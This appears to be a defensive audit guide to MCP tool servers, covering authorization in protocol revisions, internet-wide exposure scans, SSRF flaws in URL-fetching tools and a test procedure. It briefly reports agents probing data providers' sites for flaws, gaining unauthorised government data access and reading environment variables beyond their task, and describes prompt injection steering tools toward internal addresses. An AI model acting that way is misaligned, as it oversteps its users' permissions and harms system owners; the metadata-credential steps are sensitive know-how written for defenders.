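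A vendor can truthfully describe a server as conforming to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification even if the server requires no credentials from its callers. The specification's authorization page states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". Its firm rules, such as the one that servers "MUST implement OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata", apply only to implementations that support authorization. Even then, the page says that HTTP servers "SHOULD" conform, which in internet standards means a strong recommendation that allows justified exceptions. A server that accepts a fixed API key can therefore also conform to the specification.

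Authorization has been optional in the Model Context Protocol ever since OAuth was added. The sentence making it optional appears in both the March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the November 2025 revision. Zhou and colleagues overstate the March revision's requirements when they describe it as making OAuth 2.1 mandatory for authentication over HTTP.

The rules for those who do support authorization have become stricter. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts five stages in the official change logs:

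| Revision | Change to the authorization rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for HTTP servers |
| June 2025 | Servers must accept only tokens meant for them and must publish which authorization server issues those tokens |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves by a web address that describes them, instead of registering with each service |
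| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one; automatic registration becomes a deprecated fallback |

The current MCP revision dates from July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced it as the fifth release. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes the next release as still planned, with agent identity and security for companies among its priorities. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, presents the July changes as clarifications and checks for parties that already use OAuth. The changes do not require open servers to restrict access.

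A new revision doesn't change servers that are already running, and Dhamsania warns in a headline that older ones may not have kept up. If a 2025 document lists "OAuth support", the server it describes may never check whether a token was meant for it, because that check became a requirement only in June of that year.

It is hard to measure how many servers support only older revisions because, under the rules at the time of Censys' survey, a server replied with the version a client asked for if it supported that version. In the survey, 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 revision and under 2% reported a later one. If Censys' scanner asked for the March 2025 revision, up-to-date servers would have reported it too.

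### The version in the documentation and the version that runs

Documentation describes a particular release of a program, but the running code may be a different release or a different program. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports an example that James Lagermann of the network-monitoring company Corelight found on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration fixed one MCP server to an exact release, and nobody changed it for five weeks. During that time, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the third-party packages a program relies on.

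The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it. It installed the right release of the server but ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions of about 60 packages the public Python index offered that day. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including the cryptography library, the login-token library and the MCP software kit. The code that checks a caller's token can therefore change while the version number in the inventory stays the same. When Corelight installed five servers once from lock files and launched them directly, their packages didn't change in 457 starts.

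Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that an auditor should expect the problem in servers that staff installed exactly as documented.

An auditor may even be reading the documentation for the wrong program. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by the security firm Glow, which studied records of real coding sessions. In Glow's example, a developer asked an agent to set up "a GitHub MCP", and the agent installed an old reference server by Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. GitHub's documentation therefore doesn't describe the server that is running, and the Anthropic server's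 archived repository gets no more security updates.

Glow looked only at sessions in which a deprecated server came up, and found that in 98% of them the agent had apparently taken the package name from the model's training data. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often installations go wrong overall. The deprecated servers contain four serious flaws that nobody plans to fix. They are also easy to miss in an inventory, because the launcher runs them directly without adding them to a dependency file or a list of installed applications.

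### Three scans of the public internet

Three groups scanned the internet in 2026 and counted the tool servers that responded. Their headline figures are easy to misuse because each has a different denominator.

| | Censys | Zhou and colleagues | *Exposed by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24–28 April 2026 | Published May 2026 | Four runs, 15–24 July 2026 |
| Candidates | Censys' own internet scans | 28,715, from two search engines for connected devices | Up to 4,110 per run, from 11 sources |
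| Servers counted | 12,520 services | 7,973 live servers | 640 confirmed, 414 tested |
| Contact with tools | Listed them, never ran one | Mostly the opening message; closer tests of 119 OAuth servers | Called them with test inputs |
| Headline | 687 services for "system control" | 40.55% without authentication | 91.8% without OAuth |

Censys sorted the services by matching the names of their tools against text patterns. The "system control" category covers running commands, shell access and managing processes. About 90 servers had tools named, for example, `run_command` or `shell_exec`. Censys warns that a listed tool may not work, or may require a personal token when somebody calls it.

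Censys' count also doesn't show what share of services lack authentication, because it includes only those that answered unauthenticated requests, not those that refused them. The 12,520 services don't necessarily have 12,520 different operators, since one address hosted 177 of them and 42.6% had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other. The count had passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had started scanning for MCP only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from the scan reaching more of the internet.

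Zhou and colleagues did count servers that ask for a credential, so their 40.55% (3,233 of 7,973) is the most useful of the headline rates. It may still count some deployments more than once, because the team removed duplicates only by address and port. When they examined the 1,118 OAuth servers with automatic registration more closely, they excluded 387, just over a third, as overlapping addresses or multiple instances of the same deployment. The true rate could be higher or lower if the proportion of duplicates differs between open servers and those that ask for a credential.

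The team checked a random selection of the open servers to see what data they exposed. Most were tests or demonstrations. One belonged to a customer-management system, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 company records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Its owner had meant it to be an internal service and had left out authentication by mistake. The team reported the vulnerability, which is now publicly listed as CVE-2025-61510.

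Two errors together exposed that server to the public. Someone gave an internal service a route from the internet, and the service did not require a login. Either error alone might have gone unnoticed for years. Without the public route, only people and programs on the internal network could have read the records without a login.

Padilla's sample is much smaller, but of the three groups, only he called tools widely. He found 68 vulnerabilities he considered worth reporting. He concedes that he checked the findings by hand alone and can't say how the 226 confirmed servers he didn't fully test would have compared.

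An earlier scan by the risk-management company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 open servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Some could manage Kubernetes clusters and run commands inside live containers. Zhou and colleagues counted 3,233 five months later, but the two groups searched in different ways, so the counts don't show that the problem tripled.

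### Why "no OAuth" is not "no authentication"

Padilla's 91.8% (380 of 414 servers) includes servers with static keys, which may still keep strangers out. He counted servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential in only one run, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%. He separates the two measures in his results but calls 91.8% the "rate of unauthenticated servers" in his discussion. A reader who starts with the discussion will overestimate the problem fourfold.

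Even as the share of servers without OAuth, 91.8% is probably too high for internet-facing servers in general. Padilla's scanner sent each candidate an opening message without a credential and counted the server as confirmed only if it answered normally. A server that follows the OAuth rules from the first request replies with an error, and he excluded such servers from testing. His sample therefore leaves out many well-protected servers, which may well explain most of the gap between his figure and the 69.55% without OAuth in the data of Zhou and colleagues.

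A server that uses OAuth isn't necessarily safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, an anonymous client could register any return address, so an attacker who got a user to approve a login could receive that user's authorization code. The team had excluded every server it could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded company servers.

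An inventory should record separately whether a server requires any credential, what kind it requires, and whether the check works, because an entry such as "OAuth: yes" doesn't cover all three.

### Servers missing from a second scan

On 21 July, Padilla's scanner confirmed 464 servers. On 24 July, 193 of them (41.6%) were absent. He infers that people put up MCP servers briefly and without a security review. Some of them surely do, but a server can be missing from a rescan for several reasons that don't amount to a shutdown:

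- It runs on a laptop that was asleep, or on a hosting platform that was restarting it.
- It has moved to a new address. Padilla identified servers by their web addresses, so a moved server counts as one loss and one discovery.
- It was too slow. The scanner gave up on a connection after ten seconds.
- Its owner has turned on authentication, so it now answers the scanner's opening message with an error.

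In the last case, the missing server is a success. In the others, the exposure remains or will be back in the morning.

The scanner's success rate also seems to have varied between runs. The scanner confirmed 140 servers on 18 July, 464 on 21 July and 296 on 24 July, while the number of candidates rose only from 3,485 to 3,948 and then to 4,110. The number of live servers is unlikely to have more than tripled in three days and then fallen by a third in the next three. If the success rate did vary, some of the 193 servers were probably there all along.

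A more recent protocol change is another reason. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July revision removes the opening `initialize` message, which both Zhou and colleagues and Padilla used to recognise a server. The revision also removes the session header that Zhou and colleagues used as one of their search terms. An older scanner may therefore miss a server that supports only the new revision. This can't account for much of Padilla's 41.6%, because his last run took place four days before the release, but it could easily cause an auditor using a scanner from last spring to miss servers.

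### The number 687 in two scans

Censys and Padilla both report the number 687 in connection with running commands, but they counted different things, so neither figure confirms the other. Censys counted 687 services among 12,520, while Padilla counted 687 tool instances across 640 servers, and a single server can offer many tools. If both counts are right, the match is a coincidence. Padilla also used Censys as one of his eleven sources, so the underlying servers may overlap.

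Padilla's count of 687 shell tools is also hard to reconcile with his other results. He rated 17, 41 and 35 servers "critical" in the three runs for which he reports that count, and he describes these as the servers with shell execution and no authentication. That is at most 93 different servers, which would need an average of more than seven shell tools each to reach 687. This is possible but looks high. He may have copied the figure from Censys by mistake, though nothing in his paper proves it.

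Censys' number is safer to cite because it has a published method, and it should be cited as a count of services whose tool names suggest control of a system. Adding the two numbers, or treating one as support for the other, would be a mistake.

### Demonstrations, honeypots and the missing attackers

Many exposed servers may be toys. The random sample by Zhou and colleagues supports this, and Censys acknowledges that many of the services it found may be personal projects or experiments. It found 69 services named `weather`, the name of the sample server in MCP's beginners' tutorial. Some others were probably honeypots, decoys set up to watch attackers. Censys found the name `prod-corp-mcp-server` on 18 hosts, along with what looked like production settings and API keys, and judged it most likely a fake.

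The objection is a good reason not to read any of these percentages as the share of companies with open production systems. But a demonstration can still be a risk if it runs on a company's own machine. An employee who puts a sample server on a cloud machine with a powerful role has exposed that machine's network position, and possibly its ambient credentials, even if all the sample data is made up. A customer database also looks much the same in a list of tool names whether the customers are real or not.

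Another objection is that nobody seemed to be attacking these servers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet-wide scanning, set up three MCP honeypots in 2025. One was open, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's machine with an exposed key, to see whether anyone would use the key. According to *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots*, a commentary on the test, none of them received a payload or exploitation attempt aimed specifically at MCP. The commentator finds it strange that GreyNoise didn't even see security companies scanning, and notes that the test had no decoy whose code was public on GitHub.

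The result was reasonable evidence about 2025, when there were fewer servers to attack. No newer honeypot results seem to be public, but the situation must have changed at least partly, because Censys, Zhou and colleagues, and Padilla have all since sent MCP messages to thousands of addresses. Padilla's tests included attempts to inject database commands. Attackers have also shown an interest in MCP. Help Net Security reports that in June 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud malware infected MCP-themed Python packages and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. None of this shows how often anyone attacks an exposed tool server today. An auditor can reasonably treat an open server as urgent because of what it holds, without claiming that attackers are already targeting it.

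### Exposure inside the company

Like the surveys of credentials, these scans could not detect servers reachable only from a company's own network. Padilla also excluded stdio servers and thinks locally deployed servers may be the majority. A company that doesn't appear in any of the three data sets could still have dozens of open tool servers in its offices.

The limited evidence on internal servers suggests that they are common and often badly protected. In June 2025, Backslash Security analysed 7,000 MCP servers and found hundreds that were open to anyone on the same local network, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Backslash called this problem "NeighborJack". When such a server runs on a laptop, the people who can reach it may include colleagues in an office or strangers on a café's Wi-Fi. About 70 of the 7,000 servers had severe flaws, such as excessive permissions or unchecked input.

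Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports that the security company Hush analysed around 82,000 MCP configuration files from public repositories and classified 31% of the secrets written directly into them as bearer tokens for internal MCP servers. Those servers apparently require a credential, but it is fixed and works for anyone who has a copy. Since these copies are on GitHub, the network boundary may be the only thing that still keeps strangers out. Hush inferred each secret's type from variable names and the value's appearance and did not try any of the tokens, so some may no longer work.

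An internal tool server is still exposed to anyone who gets inside the network. Bitsight's researchers, whose scan covered only public servers, warn that internal ones are dangerous too, because an attacker who has taken over one machine can move on to others. A web page with injected instructions may also be able to make an agent on an employee's laptop, already inside the network, use any tool server it is connected to. If the owner of the customer-records server had kept it internal as planned, no internet scan would have found it, but every employee, contractor and infected laptop on that network could still have queried the same 5,000 records. To find such a server, a company has to try calling it from inside its own network.

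## Why tools that fetch URLs deserve early review

A URL fetcher lets its callers send requests from the server's position on the network, and on a cloud machine it may also obtain credentials that nobody gave it. An auditor can easily overlook these risks because the tool often needs no key and "reads a web page" sounds harmless.

### How a tool without a credential can obtain one

Suppose a support team runs a tool, `read_page`, on a cloud machine so that its agent can read pages that customers mention. The tool holds no key, so its inventory record reads "Credentials: none". The caller chooses the address, and the machine connects to it from its own position on the network and returns the reply. This works as intended for public web pages, but if the caller gives the address of the metadata service, the reply may contain the temporary credentials of the machine's role. The record should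 have listed the role as an ambient credential, but an auditor who looked only at the tool's settings would not have seen it.

Injected text can also supply the URL, even to a tool that was not meant to take one. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how an attacker can make a model pass a URL where a tool expects something else, such as an event identifier. The application may then follow the URL without recognising it as malicious.

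### How a cloud machine gives out its credentials

The metadata service lets a program use other cloud services, such as file storage, without a permanent key on the machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how this works on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines.

In the original version, IMDSv1, the program requests the role's name and then the role's credentials. Both are ordinary GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page. A URL fetcher also sends GET requests, and IMDSv1 cannot distinguish them from the program's.

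The second version, IMDSv2, which Amazon introduced in 2019, adds a session:

1. The program sends a PUT request, a type that websites rarely use, with a header stating how long the session should last (six hours at most).
2. The metadata service returns a secret session token.
3. The program includes this token in a header of every later request.

A tool that lets its caller choose only the address can't get a token, because it sends a GET request and the token requires a PUT. AWS's service also rejects token requests that carry the `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add. By default, the reply containing the token can travel only one network hop, so a machine misconfigured as an open router can't pass it on.

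IMDSv2 still can't distinguish requests a program makes for itself from those it makes for someone else. If a tool lets its callers choose the method and the headers, a caller can request a session token and then use it, just as a legitimate program would. The token works only on the machine that requested it, but that doesn't stop the caller, because the tool server sends both requests from that machine. The table applies when the machine has a role and the tool can reach the metadata service and returns its replies.

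| What the caller can choose | Machine accepts IMDSv1 | Machine accepts only IMDSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Can obtain credentials | Cannot start a session |
| Address and method | Can obtain credentials | Cannot supply the required headers |
| Address, method and headers | Can obtain credentials | Can obtain credentials, in more steps |

AWS found that IMDSv2 protects against the vast majority of SSRF vulnerabilities. That analysis predates agent tools, and IMDSv2 may protect them less well because general-purpose API tools are often designed to let callers set HTTP methods and headers.

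The hop limit sometimes prevents a tool server in a container from using the machine's role, since the container's virtual network can count as an extra hop. But operators often raise the limit to two to allow this access, so an auditor has to check the setting.

Many machines still accept the old version, IMDSv1. The monitoring company Datadog measures the share of its customers' EC2 machines that enforce IMDSv2, meaning they refuse IMDSv1. Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* reports that this share rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reports that it had reached about half by the 2025 study, but that new machines often accept both versions by default. A machine that accepts both is still at risk even if all its own software has moved to IMDSv2, because an attacker can choose to use IMDSv1.

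Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protection by default, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*. But their metadata services require a fixed header instead of a session, so a tool that lets callers set headers can meet this requirement in one request.

Unlike the session token, the role's credentials usually work outside the machine. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) warns that an attacker can use stolen cloud credentials from anywhere unless the customer has restricted them to trusted accounts or networks. It also lists the Shai-Hulud family among the malware that searches the metadata service for credentials.

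### Two flaws in Grafana's server

Grafana is a program that displays an organisation's metrics and logs, and its MCP server lets agents query them. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Pillar Security found in that server. One concerned who could call the server, and the other concerned where it could connect.

The server held a token for a Grafana service account but did not authenticate its callers. It checked only the format of the session ID, a value that links a client's requests to one another, so a caller could make one up. With an invented ID, Fogel's team listed the tools and called `grafana_api_request`, which sends requests to Grafana. A canary standing in for Grafana recorded the service account's token, which the caller had never possessed.

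Such a check can easily mislead an auditor. If a server rejects requests that have no session ID, an auditor who tries just one such request may record that the server requires a login. Pillar had already found a server for the database Dolt that appeared to reject unauthenticated requests but ran the tool calls in them anyway.

The other flaw was in the `X-Grafana-URL` header, which let a caller tell the server which Grafana to contact. Grafana Labs, the company behind the program, had already made the server reject addresses with embedded login details, according to its *github grafana/mcp-grafana v0.12.0*. Its security advisory of 15 July, *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), then disclosed a more serious problem. An attacker without a login could make the server send its service-account token to the attacker's own host. Version 0.17.1 fixes this flaw,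 CVE-2026-15583, which scored 8.6 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

The fix stopped the server from sending its token to unintended hosts, but the server still connected to them and returned their replies. Operators who upgraded had good reason to think the fix also blocked requests to internal services and metadata endpoints, because the July advisory also lists those requests among the consequences of the vulnerability.

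Fogel's team showed this with more canaries. One recorded a POST request with a body the caller had chosen, and the caller received its reply. The team then imitated IMDSv2. A PUT request with the lifetime header obtained a session token, and a second request used that token to retrieve fake credentials. The team did not contact a live Grafana instance or a real metadata service, so the tests show that the server passed on the caller's method and headers and returned the replies, but not how many installations could reach a real metadata service. Fogel notes the same limit.

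Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) confirms that the company's earlier fix had not restricted request destinations. It scores the new flaw, CVE-2026-19516, at 9.1 and lists 1.1.0 as the first fixed version. The score assumes that the attacker has some privileges, in this case permission to call the tool. On a server without authentication, anyone who can reach the port can call the tool, and the same formula gives 9.9.

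| Version | What it changed | What a caller could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12.0 | Rejected addresses with login details embedded in them | Have the server send its token to a host of the caller's choice |
| 0.17.1 | Kept the token away from unintended hosts | Send requests to any host the server could reach, and read the replies |
| 1.1.0 | Removed the header; added optional caller authentication | Use the service account through the tools, if nobody has turned authentication on |

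The last row matters to anyone who has already upgraded. According to Grafana Labs' release notes, *github grafana/mcp-grafana v1.1.0*, the server authenticates callers only if an operator configures a token for them. Without one, it logs a security error but still starts on a network address.

Grafana Labs told Pillar that it regarded token authentication as a security improvement, not a vulnerability fix. This position is defensible because MCP makes authorization optional, but as a result, only the destination flaw entered the public list of vulnerabilities. A scanner that checks version numbers against that list may therefore pass a server on 1.1.0 even if everyone in the office can use its service account.

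The danger from `X-Grafana-URL` came mainly from people and programs that could send HTTP requests directly to the server. Text on a web page can influence the arguments a model writes, but the client software normally sets the headers. A server running over stdio receives no HTTP headers.

### MarkItDown and the figures quoted with it

Microsoft's MarkItDown server converts documents to Markdown, a plain-text format that models read easily. *Otto Support*, an article by the security-testing company Bishop Fox, explains that the server's `convert_to_markdown` tool, which takes an address, did not restrict private or internal ones. The tool also accepted addresses of local files, so a caller could read files from the server's disk.

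The security company BlueRock disclosed the problem in January 2026. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports that the tool could obtain AWS credentials if it ran on an EC2 machine using IMDSv1. Microsoft replied that this posed no significant risk, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it was not designed for. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* says that when OX researchers reported their own findings, Microsoft rejected the report as describing intended behaviour.

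Microsoft's reply is reasonable for the common case of someone who runs the converter on a laptop for their own documents. That person can already read those files, and the laptop has no cloud role. The reply is weaker for an agent, because text in a document may lead the model to convert an address the user never mentioned. Bishop Fox relays the advice to make the server listen only on its own machine, since the server doesn't support authentication. This prevents other machines from calling the server directly, but the agent can still call it, and it can still connect to the same addresses.

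BlueRock also examined other servers, and writers often repeat its headline figure without describing the sample. Security Horror's blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) gives the figure as 36.7% of more than 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers. Bishop Fox's heading mentions 2,500 servers, which seems to be the same result, since 36.7% of 7,000 is 2,569. This number counts servers that fetch URLs in a similarly unrestricted way, not companies that run MarkItDown, and BlueRock called those servers potentially vulnerable.

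*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a far lower figure, based on source code. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for signs that they fetch addresses without checking them, and found such signs in 191, or 1.33%. He examined 42 of the scanner's findings by hand and 30 were genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.95%.

The two results differ by a factor of almost 40, probably because they count different things. BlueRock's figure seems to include any server that could fetch URLs without restriction. Kraishan looked for three patterns in at most 40 files per repository, and regards his corrected figures as lower bounds. Neither study measured how many servers could reach anything worth protecting from where they run. A list of its own fetchers is therefore much more useful to a company than either percentage.

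### auth-fetch-mcp and its incomplete patch

The package auth-fetch-mcp fetches web pages that require a login. *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of known software flaws, covers two of the package's tools. One, `auth_fetch`, returned the content of any address, including those of metadata services and databases on the same machine. The other, `download_media`, saved what it fetched to a folder the caller could choose. If that folder was shared, another program on the machine could read the result, so an auditor can't dismiss a fetcher just because nothing sensitive appears in the chat.

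The tool's description made misuse more likely because it included the instruction that the tool "MUST be used instead of Fetch/web_fetch when the page requires login". A model might then choose the tool whenever a text mentions a private page, and an attacker can easily write such a text.

Version 3.0.1 added a filter for private addresses, but a later entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026) reports that the filter failed to recognise the machine's own address in one alternative notation. A network address can be written in several ways, and the filter may interpret them differently from the program that opens the connection. Hardy had the same doubt about forbidden file names. An auditor who finds "SSRF fixed" in a changelog should record it as a claim to test.

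Grafana's first fix protected the credential but didn't restrict the destination, whereas the auth-fetch-mcp filter restricted destinations but failed to block some it should have. Upgrading from a vulnerable version was worthwhile in both cases, but it wasn't enough to close the finding.

### Fetchers under other names

Few of these tools have "fetch" in their names, so an auditor should look for anything that makes the server connect to an address a caller can influence.

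| Kind of tool | Where the address comes from |
|---|---|
| Document converter | A "document" argument that also accepts web addresses |
| Image or file importer | A link to the picture, or a link inside the imported file |
| Webhook or notification tool | The address that should receive the message |
| API tool with a changeable host | An argument, a request header or a setting |
| Plugin or update installer | A download link, or a redirect from that link to another address |
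| Login-discovery code | Another server's reply |

Even a tool with a specific name can reach more sites than the name suggests. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker could use the `youtube-to-markdown` and `bing-search-to-markdown` tools in mcp-markdownify-server to send requests to other addresses and read the replies.

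Another tool, `get-html-skeleton`, returned the structure of a web page. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, explains that the tool checked only that the address began with `http` or `https` and had valid syntax. The address of a metadata service passes that test, so an auditor who finds a function called something like `isValidHttpUrl` still has to read what it checks. The developers removed the tool in version 0.9.12.

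The catalogue that a server sends in reply to `tools/list` is a good place to start. If the auditor has saved the reply as `tools.json`, this command prints the names of tools whose inputs mention an address:

```bash
jq -r '.result.tools[]
  | select(.inputSchema | tostring
  | test("url|uri|link|host|endpoint|webhook"; "i"))
  | .name' tools.json
```

The search lists too many tools, since "during" contains "uri", but a reviewer can discard the false matches quickly. The tools it misses are a bigger problem. For example, it would miss Grafana's header, which was not an input of any tool and which the company's release notes describe as undocumented.

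The popular community server mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Jira and Confluence, had a similar flaw. Before version 0.17.0, callers could use two headers to choose the address the server connected to. The server read these headers in code that handled every incoming request, and Bishop Fox notes that no individual tool contained the flaw. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports that, by default, the server listened on all network interfaces without authentication. Anyone on the same network could therefore use a developer's laptop as a proxy into the company. To catch such flaws, an auditor has to find every place where the code opens a connection and trace where the address comes from.

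Redirects can also hide a destination. Bishop Fox describes a flaw in the agent program OpenClaw, whose plugin downloader followed redirects without checking them, so a URL that looked safe could lead to an internal address.

Login-discovery code is perhaps the least obvious URL fetcher. When a client connects to an MCP server that requires a login, the server can reply with the address of a document explaining where to log in. Belt's *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* reports that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched this address before checking that it belonged to the same server, even if no user called a tool. Belt tested this with a canary and reported it to Anthropic, which was already tracking the problem. The SDKs may have changed since, so exposure may depend on the installed version. This code is part of the client, but a gateway that connects to other MCP servers is also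 a client, and it makes these requests from the company's network.

Login discovery and webhooks usually don't show the reply to whoever chose the address. That makes them less dangerous but not harmless, because some internal services act on a request as soon as it arrives. They are also harder to assess. *Exposed by Design* reports SSRF against Amazon's metadata service because the server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a metadata service normally answers in milliseconds, so the request may well never have reached it.

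### Agents that choose their own destinations

An agent can contact an unexpected address without being attacked. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports that the AI research organisation Transluce found that agents probed data providers' sites for flaws during routine tasks. Australia has also disclosed that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government information.

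The coding assistant showed the same behaviour on a smaller scale when it read all of a PC's environment variables because it couldn't find its configuration file. An agent that meets an obstacle may try something its user neither asked for nor expected, and an agent with a URL fetcher may try another address.

These incidents don't show how often an agent inside a company would try an internal address, but they undermine the common defence that a fetcher's users only ask for public pages. An auditor can check the fetcher's logs for requests to private addresses and ask whether any user mentioned them. If the tool keeps no such log, the defence relies only on the users' good intentions, and the agent may request addresses they never asked for.

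### Whether shell and database tools should come first

A shell tool is more powerful than a URL fetcher because anyone who can run commands on a server can fetch URLs with a standard program, using any HTTP method and headers, and can also read files and environment variables. If an auditor finds a shell tool that strangers can call, someone should shut it off before anyone reviews the fetchers.

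SSRF doesn't rank first in counts of vulnerabilities either. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI agents to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for flaws. They drew a random sample of 2,287 results, had another agent narrow it to 438, and confirmed 93 of those by hand. SQL injection, in which a caller slips commands into a database query, accounted for 26% of the confirmed flaws, running unauthorised commands for 22.5%, access to files outside the intended folder for 19%, and bypassed authentication for 7.5%. These four categories total 75%, so SSRF accounted for at most a quarter.

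But these are counts of programming errors, and a fetcher can be dangerous without containing one. As Microsoft's reply about MarkItDown illustrates, a developer may regard fetching any address as the tool's whole purpose, just as a shell tool is meant to run the commands it receives. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which tools give a caller the most power.

Fetchers deserve early review because an audit can easily miss them. An auditor will notice a tool called `run_command` immediately. A database tool has an account whose effective permissions are already in the inventory, and those permissions normally limit the damage. (Some databases can open network connections from within a query, which makes the database tool a fetcher too.) A document converter that fetches URLs has a harmless-sounding name and often no credential, so an auditor who starts with the tools known to have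 the most permissions will reach it last. Until someone tests it, nobody knows whether it can reach only the public web or internal admin panels as well.

The test also takes little effort. One request to a canary on an internal address usually shows whether the tool can connect there, and the auditor doesn't need the source code. The urgency of any repair depends on the result, so a fetcher that can reach very little may drop to the bottom of the list within an hour.

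Suppose `read_page` ran in a container with no cloud role, no secrets, and no route to anything except the public web. Bishop Fox points out that SSRF would then give an attacker nothing useful, even if the tool's own checks failed. It would be far more urgent to review the invoice tool from the earlier examples, whose account can delete invoices.

Even then, the pages that `read_page` fetches may contain injected instructions. If the agent has also read private data, those instructions could make it leak the data by requesting a URL that contains it. Requests would also come from the company's own IP address, which a business partner's firewall may trust. An auditor should move the tool down the list only after confirming that the agent handles no private data and that no partner trusts the address.

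## Testing who can call a tool and where it can connect

The inventory, documentation and code suggest who should be able to call a tool and where it should connect, but someone has to test whether the running system matches them. The procedure below is only for systems that the organisation owns. It needs little more than `curl`, a program that sends single web requests, and two small web servers to act as canaries.

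### Before the first request

These tests look like an attack to anyone watching the network, so an auditor needs written authorisation from each system's owner and from whoever runs security. The authorisation should name the tool servers, the machines that will send the requests, the dates and hours, and a person who can stop the test. It should also rule out changing data, sending messages to customers and retrieving live credentials. The auditor should also check the terms of any hosting platform, because the company owns only its deployment there and the platform may restrict testing. Testing a copy of a tool server in a contractor's own account also requires the contractor's consent.

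The test window should fall when the tools' owners are at work and nothing critical is running. For the invoice tool, that excludes the last days of the month. Nobody should deploy changes during the window, because then the auditor couldn't tell which version produced which result.

The public canary is on the internet, outside the company's network. The internal canary has a private address, preferably in a different part of the network from the tool servers. Both return a known phrase and record the time, the source address and the path of each request. Every test uses its own path, such as `/t/0412`, so each log entry matches one test.

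A canary should record the names of the headers it receives but not their values. A flawed tool may send its own token with the request, as Grafana's server did, and recording the values would then leave a working credential in the auditor's log. The auditor should also fetch both canaries from a machine that is certain to reach them. Otherwise, if a canary records nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the tool failed to reach it or the canary is broken.

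### Predictions from the documentation

Before testing, the auditor writes down what each claim in the documentation implies. *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector*, from the security company Tenable, describes how reviewers check agent tools submitted to the company's public registry. They install each tool in a clean, isolated environment using only the documented steps, compare its behavior with the documentation's claims, and record any discrepancy as a finding. An auditor can make the same comparison but has to test the deployed copy, because a clean environment lacks the firewall rules, proxies and cloud roles being audited.

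Suppose that the support team's `read_page` tool runs on a server called `support-mcp`, in a container on the cloud machine `sup-web-01`. It listens on port 8080, and staff reach it through a proxy that asks for the company login. The auditor's list might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All access requires a company login" | README | A call without a credential fails from everywhere | Any tool result |
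| "Only the login proxy can reach the server" | Network diagram | Other machines cannot connect to port 8080 | Any reply from port 8080, even an error |
| "Reads public web pages" | Tool description | The tool reaches the public canary but not the internal one | A record at the internal canary |
| "Supports token authentication" | Vendor's website | None | Nothing |

The last claim is about the software in general, so testing this copy can't disprove it. The auditor should instead ask the owner whether anyone has set a token on this copy, then test the answer. Pluto Security reports finding MCP servers whose READMEs described security settings that the code never checked, and others that advertised OAuth scopes without enforcing them.

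Writing down predictions before testing makes unexpected results harder to explain away. Without them, an auditor who sees port 8080 accept a connection from an office laptop may be tempted to decide that "only the login proxy" meant "only the office".

### Comparing the settings that control incoming calls

Four settings together determine which machines should be able to connect: the addresses on which the server listens, the ports its container publishes, the firewall rules and the proxy's routes. On a Linux machine with Docker, these commands show the first two:

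```bash
sudo ss -ltnp
docker port support-mcp
```

In `ss` output, `0.0.0.0:8080` means that a process is listening on port 8080 on every IPv4 interface. An entry beginning with `[::]` covers every IPv6 interface and often IPv4 as well. The container has its own list of listening addresses, so the auditor also has to run `ss` inside it.

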